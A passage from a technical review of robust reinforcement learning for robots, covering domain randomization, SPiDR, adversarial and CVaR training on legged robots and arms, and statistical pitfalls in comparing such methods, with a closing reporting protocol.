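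Memory mostly hurt this arm's performance, though it had helped the arm that Peng and colleagues trained. Adding memory reduced success at reaching from 62 to 14 percent under randomization and from 86 to 10 percent under random forces. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that episodes of six to eight seconds may have been too short for a policy to infer the dynamics. Two methods that estimate the dynamics explicitly also failed, with at most 5 percent success at reaching.

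### How SPiDR keeps a robot within its safety budget

A policy trained with randomization can meet its safety budget on average over many simulators and still exceed it on a particular robot. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method of the same name, which did well on the simulated robot tasks of Chen and colleagues. It keeps domain randomization but makes the policy pay an extra cost where the simulators disagree about what will happen next. At each training step, the program does the following:

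1. Let the policy act in a simulator with randomly drawn dynamics.
2. Compute the next state for the same starting state and action in n further simulators, each with different dynamics.
3. Measure the variance of each coordinate of the state across these n predictions, and add up the variances.
4. Multiply the sum by a number λ and add the result to the safety cost.

The policy therefore trains on the cost

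$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\ldots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

where s′_{i,j} is coordinate j of the next state in simulator i. A standard method for safe reinforcement learning then keeps the total of this cost within the budget. If a car turns gently, simulators with different tyre friction predict nearly the same position, so the penalty is small. In a sharp turn the predictions spread out and the penalty rises, which steers the policy towards movements that work with any plausible friction. On a quadruped, disagreement peaked when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

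The paper proves that the cost on the real robot cannot exceed the simulated cost plus a term that grows with the distance between the simulated and real dynamics. A policy that stays within budget under a penalty at least as large as that term will therefore also stay within budget on the robot. However, the required λ can't be calculated without data from the robot, so the designer has to choose it. No choice of λ helps when the simulators all leave out the same effect and make the same wrong prediction, because the penalty is then zero.

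In tests on three simulated tasks, eight extra simulators were enough to keep the policy within budget, and training with up to 32 took only slightly longer than ordinary randomization.

The hardware tests used a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Policies trained with ordinary randomization met the safety budget in their training simulators but far exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR's policies met it on both. On the car, SPiDR also did better at the task, because the randomized policy drove faster and often overshot the target. On the Go1, both methods lost about the same amount of reward when moved from simulation to hardware. The safety result on the Go1 was the same when the researchers replaced SAC with PPO.

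Randomization's failure could have been predicted from simulated tests with changed dynamics, but not from the training simulators. When As and colleagues changed the dynamics between training and testing, randomization exceeded the budget on all six tasks, while SPiDR did not exceed it on any.

RAMU, the risk-averse method by Queeney and Benosman, did much worse on the Go1 than its earlier results suggested. In Queeney and Benosman's simulated tests, it was slightly safer than domain randomization, and it performed about as well as SPiDR on the tasks that As and colleagues took from the same suite. On the real Go1, it followed its commands in only 12 percent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. But As and colleagues trained RAMU with its default settings, and RAMU is designed to work from a single environment, whereas SPiDR samples many. The result suggests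 that a ranking from one set of robot bodies may not hold on another, but it is weak evidence against risk-averse training in general.

### An adversarial uncertainty set on the A1

*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) compared randomization with an adversary that is used only in calculating the critic's target. The method trains in the nominal environment. For each recorded step, it estimates how much a small error in the predicted next state could lower that state's value, and subtracts this amount from the critic's target. OTP is similar, but it trains networks to find the harmful errors, while this method computes them from the slope of the critic's estimates.

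The method allows larger errors where they matter more:

$$\Omega=\big\{\bar w+\alpha\tilde w:\ \lVert\tilde w/d\rVert_2\le 1\big\},\qquad d=\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla_w V(s')$$

Here w̄ describes the default dynamics, V is the estimated value of a state, and α sets the size of the set (not the α of CVaR). The vector g measures how sharply the value changes with each parameter. In the paper's example, a particle moves towards a target 4 units away horizontally and 3 vertically. The value is more sensitive to horizontal friction, so horizontal friction may vary by 0.8α and vertical friction by 0.6α.

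Most of the paper's experiments ran in simulation, on six tasks from the Real-World RL Suite. The adversarial set had or tied for the best average rank on five of them, but those tests did not include domain randomization. The researchers compared it with domain randomization on a Unitree A1, another four-legged robot, using standing and walking policies trained in the Bullet simulator. They scored each policy by the 10th percentile of its returns, which emphasizes its bad episodes.

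Plain SAC had learned both tasks almost perfectly in the nominal simulator, but on the robot it failed to stand up and hardly moved its legs in the walking test. The policy trained with the adversarial set stood as well as it had in simulation, and Zhang, Wang and Boedecker conclude that their method can replace randomization for such a simple task. In the walking test, this policy moved all four legs but performed worse than it had in simulation and worse than the policy trained with randomization. The paper gives the returns only as charts, so it is hard to judge how much better randomization did.

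Randomization had an advantage in this comparison because its training used the same ranges that the paper lists for the real robot. Mass varied from 10 to 14 kilograms, motor strength by 20 percent in either direction, and sensor delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds. The adversarial set started from a single mass of 12 kilograms and no delay, although the researchers name noisy and delayed readings as a main difficulty in the walking test. The result therefore favours randomization when a designer knows roughly how the simulator is wrong, but it doesn't show which objective would be better if both methods had that knowledge.

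### Training on difficult dynamics, and attacking finished controllers

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) also searches for difficult dynamics, but without rewarding an opponent for the policy's failures. A second learner proposes dynamics parameters for the training episodes and earns a reward when a classifier can tell the policy's behaviour under those parameters from its behaviour under the default ones. Once the policy behaves under some parameters as it does under the defaults, the learner earns less for proposing them and shifts to others.

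Mehta and colleagues compared active randomization with uniform randomization on a small robot arm, the Poppy Ergo Jr, which had to reach a point or push a puck. They changed the dynamics by altering the strength of the motors and using a slippery or a rough puck. Active randomization did about as well as uniform randomization or better, and its results varied less. In simulation it had led more clearly on the hardest dynamics, so the ranking broadly held on the real robot, with some ties. They trained five policies per method and tested each on 25 goals, which makes it less likely that one lucky training run decided the result.

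Learned adversaries can also test a controller after training. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One of these controllers had guided robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in real underground environments. The adversary could give misleading speed commands, falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation, and push its body or feet.

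The reward for most adversaries is the negative of the policy's return. This works badly for a walking robot because its return mainly measures how closely it follows speed commands, so the adversary may learn only to make it walk slightly too slowly. Shi, Zhang and colleagues instead penalised the adversary for every step before the robot failed. They also limited how abruptly an attack could change, because attacks otherwise jumped between extremes, unlike real sensor errors.

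Small, well-timed errors in the orientation estimate could destabilise even the competition controller on flat ground. The researchers also demonstrated attacks on the real robot, but without pushes, because they could control the forces only in simulation. A controller can therefore perform well in the field and still have serious weaknesses, since ordinary use may never produce the sequence of errors that causes a fall.

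Shi, Zhang and colleagues continued training the controllers with the same attacks in some episodes and randomization in the others, since too many attacks made the robot overcautious. In one simulated experiment, the first attacker could push the robot in only one direction. After the controller had trained against it, a new attacker that could push both ways made the robot fall again, mostly with pushes in the direction the first attacker could not use. This is the overfitting that Vinitsky and colleagues described with their crosswind example.

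### CVaR on legged robots

Most uses of CVaR training on real robots rely on critics that predict a whole distribution of returns. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (Shi, Bai and colleagues, 2023) trained such a critic for the Unitree Aliengo, another four-legged robot. The critic estimates 64 points of the distribution of future returns from the current state, and the policy maximises the average of the lower half, which is CVaR at α = 0.5. Unlike EPOpt, this method does not discard whole episodes.

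At each step where the robot tilted too far or strained its joints, the simulator also had a one in 10,000 chance of applying a large penalty. This penalty hardly changes the mean return, but it lowers the worst returns. The method is still only mildly risk-averse, because CVaR at 0.5 can at most double the weight of any outcome.

Shi, Bai and colleagues report that the real robot withstood pushes and moving loads and recovered after missing a step. Training also included domain randomization, so these results can't be attributed to CVaR alone. They expected the cautious CVaR policy to do worse in ordinary conditions and proposed switching between it and a policy trained to maximize the mean return. Their method uses the cautious policy when the middle half of the predicted returns covers a wide range.

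Hardware results are also harder to score when a controller is cautious. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an operator can adjust how much risk the controller takes. When commanded to walk up a large step, the ANYmal robot stayed put in the risk-averse setting and followed the command in the risk-seeking one. The risk-seeking setting would score better in a test that counts completed climbs, but might score worse in one that counts falls.

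*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) explains that a positive CVaR at level α also limits the probability of a return of zero or less to α. But if the CVaR is computed in simulation, this limit holds only for the simulated distribution of returns, and the real robot's distribution may differ.

### Why the hardware evidence is thin

Hardware trials take time and supervision, so even the larger studies run few of them compared with simulated benchmarks.

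| Study | Robot | Training compared | Real trials | Did the simulated order hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valassakis and colleagues | Sawyer arm | fixed dynamics, randomization, random forces | 7 or 21 per policy and task | not for fixed dynamics; otherwise yes on pushing |
| As and colleagues | race car, Go1 | randomization, SPiDR | 5 per policy on the car, 10 on the Go1 | yes, when the simulated tests changed the dynamics |
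| Zhang, Wang and Boedecker | A1 | fixed dynamics, adversarial set, randomization | 50 per policy | unclear, as the nominal simulator did not separate the methods |
| Mehta and colleagues | Poppy Ergo Jr | uniform and active randomization | 125 per method and setting | broadly, with some ties |
| Zhang, Cao and colleagues | G1 | randomization, adversary | 100 per policy | yes, with a wider gap under random disturbances |

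Ten or twenty trials can reveal only large differences. More trials with the same policy only partly solve this, because they measure how reliable that policy is, not how often the training method produces a good one. Most of these studies also used a single robot, whose particular wear and motor strength may suit one method better than another.

Real robots are also hard to test under extreme changes, where the methods should differ most. Zouitine and colleagues could make an ant's leg 75 times heavier in a simulator, but a comparable change on hardware may be impossible or may break the robot. Most trials therefore use a robot close to its normal condition, so they provide little evidence about worst-case performance, which adversarial training is meant to improve.

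Randomization is so common in robotics that researchers often build the other methods on top of it. Shi, Bai and colleagues combined it with a CVaR critic, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues added attacks to controllers that had already been trained with randomization. These experiments can show what an adversary or a CVaR term adds to randomization, but not how either would perform alone.

The Go1 experiment comes closest to comparing all three methods. It tested randomization, SPiDR and the risk-averse RAMU on one robot, but it included no adversarially trained policy and ran RAMU without tuning. The A1 experiment compared an adversarial method with randomization but had no CVaR policy.

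## Which evaluation choices can change the winner?

M2TD3 had a higher worst-case score than domain randomization on four of the five bodies in RRLS, but only its lead on the ant is clear. Chance could easily explain the other three. Which method comes first can depend on the number of training runs, the size of the test grid, how researchers combine scores, how long they train each method and how they search for good settings.

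### Are the differences larger than chance?

Training the same method twice gives two different policies because the network's starting weights and the exploration are random. Researchers therefore repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random draws. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed an anecdote. If n runs have a standard deviation of s, their mean has a standard error of s/√n, roughly how far the mean would move if someone repeated the whole experiment.

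In RRLS, the worst-case scores on the hopper were 0.86 ± 0.82 for randomization and 1.00 ± 0.65 for M2TD3, with ten runs each. The size of the gap is hard to judge because Zouitine and colleagues call the ± figures variances in one place and standard deviations in another. Their tables fit standard deviations. On the humanoid, M2TD3's ± figure is 24,317 in units of return, and one normalized point equals 7,324 units. Normalizing would divide a standard deviation by 7,324 and a variance by 7,324 squared. The normalized figure they print is 3.32, which is 24,317 divided by 7,324.

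The standard error of the difference on the hopper is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82^2}{10}+\frac{0.65^2}{10}}\approx 0.33$$

The gap is 0.14, less than half a standard error. If the true gap were 0.14, it would take about 220 runs per method for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

The same calculation works for the other bodies. The table shows M2TD3's return minus domain randomization's, with 95 percent confidence intervals based on Student's t distribution, which accounts for the small number of runs.

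| Body | Worst case, M2TD3 minus randomization | Average, M2TD3 minus randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | **2,300** (1,790 to 2,820) | **−1,920** (−2,160 to −1,680) |
| Half-cheetah | −180 (−870 to 510) | **−2,170** (−2,530 to −1,810) |
| Hopper | 29 (−110 to 170) | **−500** (−720 to −270) |
| Humanoid | 7,010 (−18,700 to 32,800) | −1,340 (−18,900 to 16,200) |
| Walker | 900 (−150 to 1,940) | −300 (−970 to 370) |

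Bold marks the intervals that exclude zero. Randomization clearly leads on average on three bodies, while M2TD3 clearly leads in the worst case on one. These results support the usual claim that randomization wins on average much better than the claim that worst-case training wins in the worst case.

An interval that includes zero does not show that two methods perform equally well. On the hopper, the data don't rule out an advantage of 170, which would be large compared with M2TD3's worst-case return of 274.

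Tanabe and colleagues use ± for the standard error, so their tables need a different calculation. On the hopper with three varied parameters, M2TD3 had a worst-case score of 284 ± 25 and domain randomization had 210 ± 35. The gap of 74 is 1.7 standard errors. A reader who mistook the ± figures for standard deviations would divide them by √10 again and get a gap of 5.4 standard errors, which would look decisive.

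M2TD3 had a better worst case than domain randomization on 13 of the 19 tasks, but a fair coin gives 13 or more heads in 19 tosses about 8 percent of the time. The size of each gap is more informative than the number of wins. M2TD3 is clearly ahead on five tasks and borderline on a sixth, while randomization is clearly ahead on one. Neither method is clearly ahead on the other twelve.

Some of the clear results may be due to chance. If two methods were equally good on all 19 tasks, testing each task at the 5 percent level would produce at least one "clear" difference 62 percent of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. M2TD3's lead on the ant with two varied masses easily passes this stricter test. So does randomization's lead on the half-cheetah with the narrower friction range.

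### How many runs are enough?

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every baseline with 20 seeds on eight tasks, then checked how wide the 95 percent interval would have been with fewer seeds. The interval's half-width was about 90 percent of the mean score with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five, and it narrowed little after that. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30 percent with all 20 seeds because training occasionally failed altogether.

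A narrow interval from a few runs can also occur by chance. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

Many studies compute their intervals with the bootstrap, which draws a new set of runs from the actual ones, with repetition allowed, and recalculates the score. This is repeated thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. On a single task, three runs give only 10 possible sets, five give 126 and ten give 92,378.

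Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow. This matters for Chen and colleagues' robot tasks, where they trained only three policies per method. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, but advises looking at the distribution of scores first. If the scores are close to normal, Student's t gives tighter intervals from the same number of runs.

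### Why large test grids make policies look fragile

More training runs do not remove a second problem, which affects worst-case scores in particular. Suppose a policy has a true return of 1,000 in every test environment, so its worst case is also 1,000. The evaluator estimates each return from a few episodes, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise. The lowest estimate will nearly always belong to an environment where the policy was unlucky. The expected minimum over n environments is

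$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \hat J_i\big]=1000-c_n\,\sigma$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and c_n is about 1.54 for 10 environments, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. This gives the following worst-case scores for a policy that has no weak spot at all:

| Noise in each estimate | 10 environments | 100 environments | 1,000 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 923 | 875 | 838 |
| 100 | 846 | 749 | 676 |

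Averaging over ten trained policies doesn't help, because each policy's minimum is too low by about the same amount.

This bias can reverse a ranking. Suppose policy A has a true average return of 1,000 in every environment, with noise of 60, and policy B has a true average return of 900, with noise of 20. Over 10 environments, the expected worst-case score is 908 for A and 869 for B. Over 1,000 environments, it falls to 806 for A and 835 for B, so B ranks first even though A is better in every environment. Someone who prefers B for its steadiness could measure that directly with a low percentile of single-episode returns.

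The bias is smaller for real policies because their returns differ across environments. If one environment's return is far below the rest, noise won't change which environment ranks last, so the estimate of the worst return is unbiased. The bias is largest when many environments are nearly tied for the lowest return. Worst-case training tends to produce such ties because it raises the lowest returns until others are equally low. The bias may therefore hurt M2TD3 more than a randomized policy that does very badly in just one environment.

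The number of episodes per environment also affects the worst-case score. Zouitine and colleagues ran five, and Tanabe and colleagues ran 30. If single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 112, the standard error of the average is 50 with five episodes and about 20 with 30. On a grid of 1,000 environments, the policy with no weak spot would then have a worst-case score of 838 with five episodes and 934 with 30.

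The order of averaging and taking the minimum can also change the score. Suppose one training run produces a policy that earns 0 at low friction and 100 at high friction, and a second run produces the reverse. Each policy's worst score is 0, so the average worst score is 0. If the evaluator first averages the two policies' scores at each friction level and then takes the minimum, the result is 50. The score of 0 describes the worst case for a deployed robot, which runs only one of the policies.

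The simplest remedy is to use the first set of episodes only to find the environment with the lowest estimate, then run perhaps 100 new episodes there and report their mean. For the policy that earns 1,000 everywhere, this gives 1,000 on average. The result can be too high, because the chosen environment may not be the true worst one. Publishing both numbers solves this, since the first is too low on average and the second too high. To narrow the range between them, the evaluator can retest the 20 lowest environments, then run new episodes in the worst of those.

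A low percentile is less sensitive to the size of the grid. For the same policy with noise of 50, the 10th percentile of the estimates is still too low, but it stays at about 936 on any large grid. Pairing the evaluations also helps. Chen and colleagues gave every policy the same evaluation seed in each test condition so that no method would draw easier starting positions than another.

### Combining scores from several tasks

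In RRLS, M2TD3 has a mean worst-case score of 1.00 over the five bodies, and domain randomization has 0.52. The table adds ± 1.01 and ± 1.16 to these means, but those figures are averages of the five standard deviations and don't measure the uncertainty of the means. The gap is 0.48, with a standard error of 0.34 when the errors are combined correctly, so M2TD3 does not have a clear lead.

The humanoid task accounts for 94 percent of that uncertainty, measured as variance. On the other four tasks, the gap is 0.36 with a standard error of 0.11, so M2TD3's lead is clear there but not when the humanoid is included.

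Even these figures understate the noise, because they treat the reference scores as exact. On the humanoid, scores are scaled by M2TD3's lead over TD3, which is 7,324 units with a standard error of about 9,300. TD3 could easily come out ahead in a repeat of the experiment, and the suite's formula would then give M2TD3 a score of −1 instead of 1. Chen and colleagues use fixed reference returns, which avoid this problem.

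Agarwal and colleagues studied aggregate scores on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games in which a program may train on only two to three hours of play. They trained five algorithms 100 times each and drew smaller sets of runs to imitate published studies, most of which had used three or five runs. With the median score over the games, which papers usually reported, it took 25 runs to confirm that one algorithm was 25 percent better than another, and 100 to confirm a 10 percent advantage.

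The median, like the minimum, was biased when there were few runs. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a competitor. The size and direction of the bias depended on the algorithm, so it didn't cancel out in comparisons.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean instead of the mean or median. It is calculated by pooling the scores of runs from all tasks, dropping the lowest and highest quarters, and averaging the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and needs fewer runs than the median to give a stable result.

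For robustness, however, the lowest quarter of runs may matter most. Suppose method A scores 100 in eight of ten runs and 0 in the other two, while method B scores 90 in all ten. A has the higher interquartile mean, 100 against 90, because the calculation discards both failures, but B has the higher ordinary mean, 90 against 80, and its worst run scores 90 rather than 0. The interquartile mean is useful for comparing typical performance, but a claim of robustness also needs a score that counts the failures.

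Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that exceed each possible score. In this example, A's curve drops to 80 percent just above a score of 0 and stays there until 100. B's curve stays at 100 percent until 90 and then falls to 0. With a profile, the researcher doesn't have to choose a single threshold for success, a choice that changed the winner in the five-friction example.

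### Unequal training budgets

Chen and colleagues trained SAC and the methods built on it for 1 million steps, and most methods built on PPO or TRPO for 2 million. They trained the two ATLA methods, which also use PPO, for about 5 million.

A reasonable explanation for PPO's larger step budget is that PPO can't reuse old experience as SAC does, so it usually needs more steps. In the benchmark's training curves, PPO was still improving in its second million steps. Even with more steps, PPO used less computing time than SAC. On the walker, PPO's 2 million steps took 0.8 hours on an H100 graphics processor, while SAC's 1 million took 1.6 hours. Which algorithm had the larger budget therefore depends on whether one counts steps or hours. A robot that learns on real hardware is limited by steps, while a researcher with a fast simulator is more likely to be limited by computing time.

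Chen and colleagues kept the settings from ATLA's original release. ATLA's inventors had also trained plain PPO for about 2 million steps and ATLA for about 5 million, so the benchmark repeats their comparison, including the unequal training.

Comparing each method with its own base algorithm corrects for some of this. DR-SAC and SAC have the same training budget, so the difference between them reflects the randomization, apart from chance and tuning. But ATLA's gain over PPO combines the effects of the adversary and 3 million extra training steps. Suppose PPO scores 40 after 2 million steps and ATLA scores 48 after 5 million. If PPO would have reached 47 with the longer training, the adversary contributed 1 of the 8 points. Training plain PPO for 5 million steps would separate the two effects, and each run would take about two hours at the speed measured on the walker.

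Gains over a base algorithm are also hard to compare because a strong base leaves less room for improvement. A gain of 4 points over SAC may be harder to achieve than a gain of 8 over PPO. The method with the largest gain may still produce a mediocre policy, so choosing a policy to deploy requires the final scores. The gains are still needed to judge whether an adversary helps.

Training can also be unequal when the total number of steps is the same. On the simulated robots, all methods had the same number of training interactions, but ATLA-PPO apparently used half of them to train its adversary, so its policy had about half of PPO's budget. In the main grid, it had 2.5 times PPO's budget. In RRLS, the number of steps was also equal, but M2TD3 learned from 100 recorded steps per update and plain TD3 from 256.

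The length of training can also change the ranking. On the RRLS walker, TD3 and domain randomization improved quickly at first, but M2TD3 overtook them later. RARL levelled off only near the end. A shorter training run would probably have favoured domain randomization.

### Reporting the best instead of the last

Some researchers report the last checkpoint (a version of the policy saved at regular intervals during training), and others report the best one. Reporting the best one inflates the score for the same reason that taking a minimum deflates it. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 50 points, the best one will appear about 93 points better than it is, on average.

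Agarwal and colleagues found a case where the choice of which score to report changed the winner. The published results for CURL, an algorithm for Atari games, used the highest score reached during training. An older algorithm, DER, looked worse, but it had been scored at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues used DER's highest score during training instead, it far exceeded CURL's published result.

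Chen and colleagues report results from the last checkpoint for every method except RFQI, one of the offline methods. For RFQI, they kept the method's own rule of selecting the best checkpoint.

Reporting only the best of several training runs can also change the winner, because it favours methods with erratic results. The original RARL paper compared the best of 50 RARL policies with the best of 50 TRPO policies, and RARL led by 351 points on the half-cheetah. If two methods have the same average but standard deviations of 300 and 100, the best of 50 runs will be about 450 points higher for the more erratic one.

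### Tuning on the test environments

Each method has settings that researchers must choose, such as the randomization ranges, the adversary's strength or the α of CVaR training. If they try several values and keep the one that does best in the test environments, the test no longer measures how the method handles unfamiliar dynamics.

Part of the advantage of trying more values is luck. Suppose four values of a setting are equally good, with a true score of 1,000 and noise of 50. The best of the four will score about 1,051 on average, while an equally good competitor with only one try will average 1,000. RAMU had this kind of advantage over randomization in the safety comparison. Retraining with the chosen value on new seeds removes the part due to luck.

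The other part is real information about the test, which new seeds don't remove. If the test reaches 1.4 times normal gravity, a search on the test environments will favour randomization ranges that reach about that far. The same search can fit an adversary's strength and the value of α to the test range. Chen and colleagues evidently did not fit DR-SAC's range to their main grid, since most of the grid's tests lie outside that range. Knowing the test range is legitimate if the study is about a known range, but then every method should be tuned with that knowledge.

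Ordinary settings can matter as much as those specific to a robust method. In *CRAX*, the safe methods PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O earned rewards between 25 and 34 on a task where a simulated robot pushes an object. All three limit how far PPO can change the policy in one update. Lowering that limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised their rewards to about 81 and put them ahead of FOCOPS, another method. The winner therefore depended on a setting that has nothing to do with safety.

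*Metrics for Assessing Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Environments* (Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2024) separates the training conditions from the target conditions and measures the generalization gap, which is the return under the training conditions minus the return under the target conditions. Tuning requires a third group of environments, usually called the validation set, because choosing settings on the target conditions would make the gap look too small.

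The gap between a policy's scores before and after the dynamics change shouldn't decide the ranking by itself. A policy that falls from 1,000 to 700 has a gap of 300, and one that falls from 400 to 350 has a gap of 50, but the first scores twice as high under the new dynamics.

Randomly splitting a fine grid of environments into validation and test sets leaves a near copy of most test environments in the validation set, because a policy will probably earn almost the same return at a friction of 1.0 as at 1.1. Holding out whole regions or whole parameters is safer. To study extrapolation, researchers could tune on changes in gravity and motor strength and test on changes in friction and mass. The validation environments should also lie outside the training range. Otherwise, tuning will favour narrow ranges that do well near the default and fail further away.

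### A short reporting protocol

A study that compares robust training methods could avoid most of these problems with the following steps:

1. Before training, state whether the claim concerns the average or the worst case, and whether the methods know the range of the test dynamics.
2. Divide the dynamics into training, validation and test sets by region or by parameter. Give every method the same number of tuning attempts, and tune only on the validation set.
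3. Train each base algorithm alone for as many steps as the longest-trained method built on it. Report steps and computing time, and count the adversary's steps separately.
4. Retrain the chosen settings with at least ten new seeds and test the last checkpoint. Add runs if the interval for the difference is still too wide to support a conclusion.
5. Test all policies on the same grid with the same starting conditions, and publish the number of environments and episodes.
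6. Find each policy's worst environment with one set of episodes and score it with another. Publish both values and a low percentile.
7. Give an interval for each difference between methods, corrected for the number of comparisons, and state what every ± denotes.
8. Show the results for each body before any aggregate, and normalize with fixed reference returns.
9. Publish the return of every run in every environment, so that others can recalculate the ranking with a different measure.
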